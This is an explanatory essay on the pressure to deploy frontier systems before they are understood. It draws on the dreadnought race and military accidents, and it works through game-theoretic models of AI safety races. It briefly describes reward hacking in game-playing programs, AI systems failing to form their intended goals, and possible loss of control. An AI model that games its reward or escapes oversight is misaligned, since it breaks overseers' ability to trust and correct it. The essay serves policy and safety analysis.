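# Competitive pressure to adopt frontier systems before their behavior is understood

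## What does it mean to adopt a system before its behavior is understood?

In December 1906 the Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that drove her at 21 knots. She made every other battleship second-rate, including Britain's own. Rival navies could build ships of the new type before anyone had tested one in battle, or wait to see how they performed in a war and rely until then on fleets that had just lost much of their value.

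A frontier system is one at the leading edge of capability in its field. In 1906 that meant the newest battleship; today it might mean the fastest trading system on an exchange, or a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Forced adoption means adopting such a system sooner than one's own assessment of its risks would justify, because a rival has it or soon will. "Forced" is slightly too strong, since the adopter still chooses and may even choose well. But the adopter sets aside doubts that it would have acted on if it had no rival. If a navy buys an untried gun because its admirals believe the salesman, it may be making a mistake, but this is not forced adoption.

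The definition assumes that adopters override their own judgment, but some may not have formed one. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the push for military AI leaves decisions about tolerable risk to the technologists who build the systems, when legislatures and governing bodies ought to make them. An army in that position is relying on its supplier's assessment rather than overruling its own.

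### Developing, deploying and depending

Arguments about technological races often fail to distinguish between developing a system, deploying it and depending on it, which carry different risks. Developing a system means building it. Deploying it means using it where its mistakes have consequences. Depending on it means having given up the alternatives, so that switching it off would itself do damage, perhaps because the old ships have been scrapped or the clerks who did the job by hand have left. A country can develop a weapon without deploying it, or deploy a few and withdraw them after the first accident, but dependence is much harder to undo. In *Technology Roulette* (Center for New American Security, 2018), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, took the insecurity of digital information systems as proof that countering loss of control after people have come to rely on a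 technology is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible", and that the time to do it is during design.

Internal deployment is an AI company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. If the model writes the company's software or helps build the next model, its errors already matter, and the company may come to depend on it before any customer has seen it. From outside, this looks like more development, so the line between developing and deploying AI is easy to miss.

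Armed forces can also come to depend on a system under a rule that seems to forbid it. They often promise to keep a "human in the loop", a person with the final say over any use of force. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with Danzig, points out that most modern commanders see the battle on screens, after computers have collected and merged data from radar, satellites and drones. A person who learns everything from the machine is not much of a check on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends bringing AI into military command and control, but warns that the human role could shrink to reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept".

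### What testing finds and what it misses

Buyers can know what a system can do without knowing how it will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Buyers of the American Patriot air-defense missile knew it could shoot down aircraft. Breaking Defense recounts two cases from the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which the missile hit the aircraft the system had aimed it at, but the aircraft was friendly. In the first, the system's computer mistook a British jet for an enemy, the operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The US Army then ordered the batteries off automatic mode, but one unit accidentally switched it back on after a misunderstood order, and a US Navy pilot died.

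Pre-deployment evaluation tests a system's capabilities and behavior before it goes into use. It works well for finding types of failure that testers already know about and for measuring performance in conditions they can set up, such as a gun's accuracy at a given range, a trading program's response to last year's prices, or a model's score on a set of chemistry questions. The results carry over when the system is used in conditions similar to those of the test.

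Rare failures are the plainest gap, and some arithmetic shows how large it is. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use, independently of other uses. The chance of getting through *n* tests with no failure is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who have seen no failure can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only those values of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely, and these are the values above roughly 3/*n*. So ten thousand clean tests still leave room for a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. For a ship's guns that would be superb. For a system that handles a million requests a day it could mean 300 failures daily. (This is generous to the testers, because it assumes that their tests are a fair sample of later use.)

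A short trial is often not a fair sample of a system's behavior. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, includes the case of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, that failed to stop an Iraqi missile in 1991. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running continuously for about 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in its timekeeping had grown with every hour until the radar was searching the wrong part of the sky. A trial lasting an afternoon would have shown almost no sign of the problem.

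Interactions between systems are harder to test than single systems. Ten systems make 45 possible pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and some of the hundred belong to others who will not make them available for testing. *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (Eckersley, 2018), a paper for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, described this as the greatest risk in military AI. The automated systems of opposing nations would meet for the first time in a crisis and could escalate it by accident. Adversaries also deliberately look for untested conditions. Danzig told Breaking Defense that developers of self-driving cars can at least practice on public roads, whereas no military test really reproduces what an enemy will do.

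### Why AI models are an acute case

Engineers write a conventional program line by line and can usually find the lines responsible when it misbehaves, as with the fault at Dhahran. Developers of a frontier AI model instead write a training procedure and choose the data. The model itself is a huge collection of numbers that start out more or less arbitrary. The procedure runs the model, scores its output, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers choose what to score, but they do not write the resulting behavior themselves. Many different collections of numbers could do equally well on the training cases but behave differently on cases that training never covered.

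Eckersley gave two early examples from video games. One program, trained to score points in a speedboat race, drove in loops collecting bonuses and never finished the course. Another learned to kill its own character to stay on the first level, where it could score more points. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means that a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Both were toy examples, and Eckersley's judgment at the time that AI lacked the most basic common sense now looks dated. But reward hacking has little to do with common sense, because training strengthens whatever raises the score in both weak and strong models.

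Greater capability may make the gap more serious. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Danzig's argument to artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), points out that a system might fail to form an accurate internal picture of its goals even if its developers specified and trained those goals adequately. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

*AI Fails and How We Can Learn from Them* (2020), from the American non-profit research organization MITRE, also describes two difficulties in testing such a model. First, developers keep changing the data and the model, so a good result for one version is weaker evidence about the next. Second, the designers may not know which factors drive a decision, so a tester who sees a correct answer cannot be sure that the reason for it will hold elsewhere.

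### Danzig's argument: superiority is not security

Danzig recognizes that the United States has pressing reasons to pursue better weapons, and he does not ask it to stop. He considers deterrence a strong justification, since an enemy is less likely to attack a country with superior forces. But he objects that deterrence discourages only "malevolence, not inadvertence", so weapons that protect a country from attack can still increase the danger from its own equipment.

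Danzig expects trouble from technologies that are complex, opaque, novel and interactive. Complexity lets small faults combine in ways that no designer anticipated. Opacity keeps operators from seeing faults in time, novelty leaves them without experience to draw on, and interaction spreads the effects from one system to the next. He predicts accidents, emergent effects (behavior of the whole that nobody would find by examining the parts) and sabotage, which has many openings in an opaque and heavily connected system. Rivals also copy new technology soon after it appears, and some of them will spend less on safety, so each advance adds risky systems on both sides. Danzig therefore expects progress toward superiority to raise the risk of losing control, though he admits that nobody can reliably estimate by how much.

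The Center for a New American Security report draws on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two thermonuclear bombs fell to the ground. A laboratory report later concluded that one of them was virtually "armed" when it landed, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The same collection describes a mid-1970s review that picked out four weapons systems already in the stockpile for "time urgent" evaluation because of worries about accidental detonation. The official count of American nuclear weapon accidents is 32, a figure the journalist Eric Schlosser disputes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). Breaking Defense uses the loss of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people, as its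 aviation example. A minor sensor fault made the autopilot disengage, and the junior pilot who took over pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled.

No weapon produced an accidental nuclear explosion in any of these episodes, so a defender of the nuclear build-up could say that the safeguards held, though Goldsboro makes that harder to argue. A better objection concerns the causes of accidents. Scholars of military accidents have long divided between those who think accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems and those who think a well-run organization can avoid them. *Machine Failing* departs from both camps and puts much of the blame on choices about software that senior procurement officials and contractors made long before the accident, and which "set end-users up to fail". If that is right, accidents are a less inevitable result of complexity than Danzig's language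 suggests, and better purchasing could reduce them. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who works on software safety, argues similarly in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that losses come as much from poor management of systems as from technical flaws. She doubts, however, that the US Department of Defense will give up new but "unassurable" technology even in its most crucial nuclear systems.

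These cases also can't show whether competition leads to more accidents, because they don't compare systems adopted in a hurry with systems adopted more slowly. They do give good reason to think that complex new systems produce accidents.

Danzig has since put more weight on the imperatives to adopt AI. In July 2025 he said in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* that the Department of Defense needed no wake-up call about AI but did need "to get out of bed". AI can find weaknesses in software, either to repair them or to exploit them, and he thinks whoever does so first gains an advantage that is "significant but perishable". The US National Academies warned in 2026 that without AI-enabled defenses, critical infrastructure would be vulnerable to automated attacks on a scale that human defenders cannot handle. This case for adoption is consistent with the 2018 report, which never denied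 the harm of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that racing without safeguards does not bring security, because it spreads dangerous technologies beyond anyone's control. Neither argument does much to help a defender decide how long to test a new tool it needs by next month, because attackers will have it by then.

### Three conditions for forced adoption

Competitive pressure varies by field. Three conditions should make forced adoption more likely, and each can occur without the others.

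When a new system quickly makes older ones obsolete, waiting to adopt it becomes a greater disadvantage. Testing it also becomes less worthwhile, because it will soon be obsolete too. New battleships outclassed *Dreadnought* herself within five years, and two years of trials on such a ship would use up 40 percent of her useful life.

A large first-mover advantage is a large extra reward for whoever deploys first, and rivals only need to believe in that reward to feel pressure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) to the expectation that the winner's lead will be overwhelming and enduring. Danzig's "perishable" advantage is more modest, but it can hurry people just as much, since a lead that will soon expire has to be used soon. How long the lead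 lasts matters more for what happens after adoption. Officials at IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, had a checklist for new programs that asked what first-mover advantage, if any, would last after a competitor followed. If very little would last, the adopter has accepted a lasting risk in return for a short lead.

The last condition is that failures fall partly on others. An adopter who gets all of the gain but bears only part of the loss will accept more risk than is best for everyone affected, even after calculating carefully. A navy whose untried ship sinks loses its own ship and crew, which gives its admirals some reason to be careful. But when the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in the Pacific exceeded its predicted yield in 1954, it exposed more than 600 people to fallout, and most of them had no say in the test. Danzig lists radiation, pathogens, computer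 viruses and AI systems as things that one country may release by accident and that may harm another.

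## When does competition make early deployment the rational choice?

Suppose two firms, A and B, have each built a new system. Each must decide whether to test it fully or deploy it early, without knowing what the other will do. If both choose alike, they share the market and earn 6 each. If only one deploys early, it earns 10 and the firm that is still testing earns 2. An early system fails with probability 0.2, while a tested one never fails. Each failure costs both firms 5, whichever of them caused it, because customers lose confidence in the whole industry. It also costs outsiders 40. (These numbers are only illustrative, and the units could be anything.)

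One early system therefore causes each firm an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, and two cause each firm an expected loss of 2. Subtracting these losses gives the expected payoffs.

| | B tests | B deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 9 |
| **A deploys early** | A 9, B 1 | A 4, B 4 |

If B tests, A earns 9 by deploying early and 6 by testing. If B deploys early, A earns 4 by deploying early and 1 by testing. Either way, A earns 3 more by deploying early, and B faces the same payoffs. So both deploy early and earn 4 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is also a small race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its safety standard because the others do or might.

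Neither firm has misjudged anything here. Both know the failure rate exactly, and more careful study of it would not change what they do.

### Changing one number at a time

The outsiders lose an expected 0.2 × 40 = 8 for each early system. The total gain for the firms and outsiders together is 12 with two tested systems, 2 with one early system, and −8 with two. The payoffs in the table don't include the outsiders' loss of 40, so the firms would make the same choice if it were 400 or zero. A also ignores part of the harm within the industry, because B loses 5 when A's system fails and A bears none of that loss.

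Liability makes a firm count some of the loss that outsiders bear. Suppose a court makes a firm pay an extra amount if its system fails. Each unit of liability lowers an early deployer's expected payoff by 0.2, so liability must exceed 15 units to outweigh an advantage of 3. At 16, a firm expects 5.8 from deploying early alone and 6 from testing. If its rival has deployed early, it expects 0.8 from doing the same and 1 from testing. Both firms therefore test. Fifteen is well under half of what outsiders lose, so in this example the law could change the decision without recovering the full harm.

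Moving some of the reward from the first mover to the second can also change the decision, and rules that reduce the reward for speed are meant to do this. Moving 3 units would leave an early firm with 7 and a late one with 5, before any failures, and would make the two choices equally good. Moving more than 3 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival does. Going first can still bring a larger reward, as long as the difference is too small to offset the added risk.

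Making the system more dangerous has little effect on the choice to deploy early. Early deployment brings in 4 extra units before failures, and a firm's own failures reduce its expected payoff by 5 times their probability, so deploying early remains the better choice until that probability passes 0.8. At 0.7, both firms deploy early and each expects to lose 1, because testing while the rival deploys would mean losing 1.5. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar outcome in a model of investment under uncertainty, a "suicide region" where firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. That model assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize and that everyone shares the catastrophe.

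### More rivals, and rivals who can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose any level of safety instead of only whether to test, so it can show how far a race might reduce safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

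Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, lowering safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*. The team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/µ and the expected loss is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting safety until the two are equal, at *s* = µ/(*en*), or take full precautions if that figure is 1 or more.

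Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. With µ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams are completely safe, while five choose a safety level of 0.4 and cause a disaster 60 percent of the time. A team in a crowded race probably won't win, so its shortcuts probably won't matter and seem to carry little risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

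Information has a less obvious effect. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster, again with µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

When capabilities are public, the strongest team knows its lead, Δ, over the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must lower its own to *s* − Δ to overtake, and its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is how much less it values a rival's success than its own. The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, and if the leader takes any more care than that, the runner-up will find it worthwhile to overtake. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is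 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. A lead of 1 would let it take full precautions. Ignorance is the safest condition in this model because teams that can't see a close rival don't react to one.

Both findings have exceptions. Extra teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 6 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

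Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cast more doubt on the idea that knowledge is dangerous. In their model, states that learn about each other may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety to win if they find they are close. On balance, public information is less risky than private information except in very decisive races, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* assumes the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins, however small the margin, so its warning about information probably applies best to races of that kind.

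The model also leaves out customers, later products and any chance to respond once the race has begun. It assumes that the winner suffers from its own disaster as much as everyone else does. Teams can therefore keep cutting safety to win even when they bear the harm, if they consider losing nearly as bad as the disaster. They don't when capability matters enough or enmity is low. In the two-team case above with no information, any µ of at least 2*e* gives complete safety.

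### A laggard that can wait or gamble

Competitors can often wait until they understand the technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models this choice for two rival states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches level 3 can win safely.

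A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by *e*, which again stands for enmity. Here *e* is always below 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

When the states are tied at level 2 and both wait for level 3, each will lose half the time on average, for an expected loss of *e*/2. Deploying the weaker version now will end the race with probability *h*, by victory or by disaster, and will cause a disaster with probability *d*. If the rival is waiting, deploying early is the better choice when *h* × *e*/2 is greater than *d*. With *e* = 0.5 and *h* = 0.3, a state will wait if the weaker version has a disaster risk above 7.5 percent.

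A state at level 1 has no weaker version to fall back on, so it can compete only by using technology it barely understands. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard in this position holds back unless it catches up with the leader, if it is only moderately hostile or its crude technology is not very capable. A close race is then more dangerous than one with a gap. A very hostile laggard with fairly capable technology uses it at once despite the risk. The leader may then take more risk too, hoping to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In that situation everyone is safer if the laggard catches up, because it can then compete with a version it understands.

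This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, where a narrow lead always makes the leader less careful. In the GovAI model, states gain knowledge over time, and a state that has caught up can be somewhat more cautious than before.

The draft also implies that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and both states use their most powerful versions whenever the disaster risk of each attempt is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can wait too. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to use technology they had been avoiding and, on the example's other numbers, raise the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. Further improvements below 17 percent do reduce the danger, since both states are already using their most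 powerful versions. The result also depends on the states settling on the safest pattern of behavior open to them, which real rivals may fail to do.

Reducing enmity never increases the danger in this model. Stafford and colleagues find no other factor that works so consistently.

### Testing, or letting the rival go first

A firm that holds back can also learn from what happens to its rival's product. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Toulouse School of Economics working paper 1745), Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two identical firms over two periods. Each can deploy in the first period, or run a beta test (a limited trial before release) and decide in the second whether to deploy. A system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns a firm 1 per period if the firm has no competitor in the market, while an unsafe one costs it *L* in liability. Deployment reveals for certain whether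 the system is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A beta test catches only some unsafe systems, but never wrongly flags a safe one.

The first firm to deploy a safe system gains a first-mover advantage by keeping a market share *k*, more than half, after its rival enters. The model also includes a correlation ρ between the two systems' risks, because developers build AI systems in similar ways and the two may share flaws.

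Choi and colleagues concentrate on cases where deploying for a single period loses money on average, so that (1 − λ) − λ*L* is negative. Suppose also that beta testing is perfect. Two firms that cooperated would then both test, because early deployment would cost them money and teach them nothing they couldn't learn from the test. Competing firms also consider the value of getting in first. That value is the extra market share, *k* − ½, multiplied by the probability that both systems are safe, since otherwise there would be no rival to keep out. (A further factor allows for how much the firms care about the second period.)

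Suppose, for example, that λ is 0.55, *L* is 1, ρ is 0.5, and both periods count equally. Deploying early then loses 0.10 on average, and the probability that both systems are safe is about 0.33.

- If the first mover keeps 90 percent of the market, getting in first is worth about 0.13. This is more than the loss, so both firms deploy early whatever they expect of each other.
- At 70 percent it is worth about 0.065. A firm alone in the market would lose 0.10, but two firms that enter together split the loss and pay 0.05 each. Each firm therefore deploys early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to fear of missing out.
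- At 60 percent it is worth only about 0.03, and both firms test.

Greater correlation makes the race more likely, because similar systems are more often both safe, in which case the firms have to compete for the market. Greater liability makes the race less likely. In the 90 percent case, raising *L* from 1 to 1.3 would make both firms wait.

Competition can also make deployment too slow. If beta tests are poor and the two systems are very similar, each firm wants the other to deploy first and find out whether the technology is safe. Both may then wait even when their combined profits would be higher if at least one deployed. As λ rises, with the first-mover advantage held fixed, the typical problem changes from racing to excessive waiting. At very high risk, the firms would wait in the first period with or without competition.

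Choi and colleagues conclude that liability should depend on the benefits of the technology as well as its harms. If buyers gain as much from a safe system as the firm does, a firm with no competitor should pay for half the total harm an unsafe system causes, because it collects only half the benefit of a safe one. But they don't expect such a rule to stop every race between competitors. They suggest reducing first-mover advantages, encouraging more varied technology and, if those measures aren't enough, regulating deployment directly.

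### When competition favors testing

All this assumes customers do little to reward a safer product. Suppose buyers in the opening example can tell which systems their makers have tested and will pay a premium for them. Any premium above 3 makes testing the better choice. A damaged reputation can have the same effect as liability. If the firm responsible for a failure lost more than 15 in future business, on top of the 5 that both firms lose, it would test even if no court fined it.

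Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that most industries give companies reasons of this kind to be careful. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have together made failures expensive for the companies that cause them. Companies also consist of people who may care about the harm they do, so treating companies as pure profit-seekers means assuming something close to the worst case.

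Going first may bring little advantage. A company that arrives later can copy the pioneer's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to settle the rules. Askell and colleagues accept that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they describe their analysis as covering the more pessimistic cases.

A clear leader has the most room to be careful. If firm A were so far ahead that it could finish testing and still launch before B, it would earn 10 with a tested system and an expected 9 with an untested one. Testing costs it nothing in market position. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a large enough lead allows complete safety. Askell and colleagues cite research on races with no finish line, where a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as the gap widens. (The GovAI model is a reminder that the firm or state behind may react differently.)

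Competition may even increase spending on safety, if customers who value it can switch to a rival with a safer product. Anthropic's claim to be running a "race to the top" depends on this kind of effect. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers competing firms that build products on a shared language model, and assumes that the firms and the model's provider each choose the investment in safety that brings them the most profit.

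Askell and colleagues, writing as OpenAI researchers, doubted that ordinary incentives would be strong enough for AI. Buyers can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and they can learn from its failures only after the harm has happened. Much of that harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large disaster could also cost more than the company responsible can pay, and the liability of 15 in the example works only because the firm can pay it in full.

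### Trust, repetition and being found out

Rivals who would all prefer to test might agree to do it. Askell and colleagues identify five things that make such cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for anyone who cooperates alone, a smaller gain from taking advantage of others, and a larger loss when nobody cooperates.

In the opening example, trusting B to test gives A no reason to test. If A thinks that B will test with probability *p*, testing is worth 1 + 5*p* to A and early deployment is worth 4 + 5*p*. Early deployment is therefore worth 3 more even if A is certain that B will test. But suppose confident customers bought so much more that two testing firms earned 10 each instead of 6. A would then test whenever it put the chance of B testing above three quarters, so reassurance from B could change its decision.

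Firms can also have reason to keep testing if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm values the next round at a fraction *w* of the present one, and they agree to test until one of them deploys early, after which both deploy early in every round. A firm that breaks the agreement gets 9 once and 4 in each later round, while a firm that keeps it gets 6 every round. Keeping the agreement is better when *w* is at least 0.6, or about 0.77 if cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds.

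Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out a much fuller version for AI developers in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose their speed of development continuously, from a complete pause to a sprint, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race or practice pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety research can keep up.

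If the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, firms keep to the speed of safety research without government intervention. In between, either outcome can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose two evenly matched firms would see profits grow by 20 percent a year if both raced and by 10 percent if both kept pace with safety research. If they face a constant risk of disaster for as long as they are ahead of safety research, pacing is worth more to both once that risk passes 10 percent a year. They may still race if each expects the other to. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain but doesn't remove that possibility.

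Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, since a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowledge of a rival is dangerous. Teams in that model choose only once, so a team that sees a close rival can only cut its own safety. Firms that can change speed later can use the same information to punish a sprint, and the threat may prevent one.

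### The assumptions that decide it

The pessimistic and optimistic models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about the reward for going first, who bears the losses from failures, and what buyers and rivals can see. Early deployment is most tempting when a short lead brings a lasting advantage, the people harmed can't recover their losses, and customers can't tell a tested product from an untested one. A company has much stronger reasons to test if it sells to expert buyers who will return next year and its rivals can soon copy anything it launches.

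*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people behave as the models predict. Pairs of people played a simplified race, and the analysis covered the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

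The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would matter, but they found no support for either prediction. A later, exploratory analysis found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the statistical evidence was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about shared disasters. The results do suggest that a rival's behavior can influence people more than the size of the danger, which is more consistent with the models than with the hope that higher stakes will make competitors careful.

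The optimistic case also depends on the size of the possible disaster. Reputation, liability and retaliation punish a firm after it has caused harm, so they deter best when the firm, its customers and its rivals can survive the failure. Fudenberg and Koh's firms instead restrain themselves because a disaster would end their own profits, but this requires them to recognize the risk before a disaster happens.

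## What did the dreadnought race do to testing?

Only a war could fully test a battleship, and navies before the First World War had no customers to compare their products or courts to fine them for failures. The Royal Navy could still test parts of a design in peacetime, and it tested more of HMS *Dreadnought* than the ship's reputation as a largely untried design suggests. It was less careful with the ships that followed, often planning or starting them before it had results from the previous ones.

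### A battleship in a year

A typical battleship of 1904 carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became First Sea Lord (the professional head of the Royal Navy) that October, wanted heavy guns of a single size. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where shells splashed, and when guns of several sizes fired together, they could not tell which guns had made which splashes. A single size also simplified the supply of ammunition. *Dreadnought* could fire eight 12-inch guns to one side, twice as many as her contemporaries. She was also novel in using steam turbines, in which steam spins a bladed shaft instead of driving pistons. Piston engines risked breaking down if run at full speed for long, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, while *Dreadnought* could keep up almost 21 knots continuously.

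Turbines already had a fair record in smaller vessels. The yacht *Turbinia* had reached 34 knots in 1897, and two destroyers and several small passenger ships had used them since. The Admiralty tested the hull as a model in a water tank and went through seven versions. It could not test the all-big-gun battery in the same way, since no ship had one, so it relied on reports from the Russo-Japanese War. The fleets had fought at up to 14,000 yards in the Yellow Sea, and a Royal Navy captain reported that 12-inch fire was accurate and powerful while 10-inch shells went unnoticed. Fisher picked every member of the design committee and presided over it himself, and it could consider only what the Admiralty had already decided. A more skeptical committee might have asked whether a couple of battles were enough evidence.

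Portsmouth Dockyard laid the keel of HMS *Dreadnought* on 2 October 1905 and sent the ship to sea for trials on 3 October 1906, with up to 3,000 men working a 69-hour week. The famous one-year figure depends partly on what is counted. The naval historian Wright (2021) puts the real building time at about 14 months, and the dockyard had been stockpiling material and making parts since May 1905. Even so, the work was faster than the two years that Ross (2010), in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, gives as the norm for a large British warship.

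The Admiralty put the cost of HMS *Dreadnought* at £1.68 million, against about £1.5 million for a ship of the *Lord Nelson* class, the last of the old type. In April 1906 Sir William White, a former head of British warship design, argued that the true figure must be much higher, because the Admiralty would have had to order complicated parts under earlier budgets. He also complained that the rush disrupted other work and that no yard could repeat it.

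### What the trials found

The finished ship did well. She made 21.6 knots in October 1906, and from January to March 1907 Captain Reginald Bacon took her to Trinidad and back, working her engines and guns hard. He reported that nobody on the design committee had "dared to hope" for such success. Bacon had sat on that committee and had been Fisher's assistant, so he was hardly neutral, but the cruise did reveal real faults. The steering engines needed replacing, and the magazines, where ammunition is stored, needed cooling machinery because the British propellant, cordite, decays faster when warm. The designers had also put the foremast behind a funnel, which left the men directing the guns in hot smoke. The navy dealt with the steering and the cooling but never moved the mast.

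The Admiralty had planned to order no more such ships until it had these results. But the March 1906 budget provided for four more armored ships, presumably of *Dreadnought*'s type, though the government later cut them to three. Ross notes that ministers put off the shipbuilding vote until about June, presumably to learn from the trials, but *Dreadnought* did not go to sea until October.

Active service could also interrupt testing. In 1909 the navy gave *Dreadnought* a prototype director, a sight high on the mast from which one officer could aim and fire all the main guns together. The navy later removed the device because it interfered with the ship's duties as flagship of the Home Fleet. *Dreadnought* probably didn't get a permanent director until 1916.

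### How quickly ships lost their value

Britain's previously unassailable lead in older battleships counted for much less once *Dreadnought* had outclassed them, and a rival could start again almost level. Germany had been laying down two battleships and an armored cruiser every year since 1900. According to *Dreadnought Gunnery and the Battle of Jutland* (Brooks, 2005), Germany delayed its 1906 battleships to redesign them around twelve 11-inch guns, and the first two entered service in the autumn of 1909. Britain's head start over Germany in having such ships had lasted less than three years, and Britain itself had only four dreadnought battleships by then.

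Germany's first dreadnoughts, the *Nassau* class, copied only part of the British design. They kept piston engines and had a designed speed of 19 knots. The United States laid down its first two dreadnoughts in December 1906 and finished them in early 1910.

In 1908 Germany decided to start building three battleships and one battlecruiser, a faster type of big-gun ship, every year until 1911. Campaigners in Britain took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and the government obtained the power to build eight ships under the 1909–10 budget. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 20 dreadnought battleships and nine battlecruisers in service, while Germany had 13 battleships and four battlecruisers. Germany had begun to fall behind before the war, and by 1912 it had to give a growing share of its military budget to the army.

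Meanwhile the ships themselves kept changing:

| Ship or class | Entered service | Displacement (long tons) | Main guns | Designed speed | Thickest side armor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreadnought* | 1906 | 18,120 | Ten 12-inch | 21 knots | 11 inches |
| *Invincible* class (battlecruisers) | 1908 | 17,250 | Eight 12-inch | 25 knots | 6 inches |
| *Nassau* class (German) | 1909 | 18,575 | Twelve 11-inch | 19 knots | 11.8 inches |
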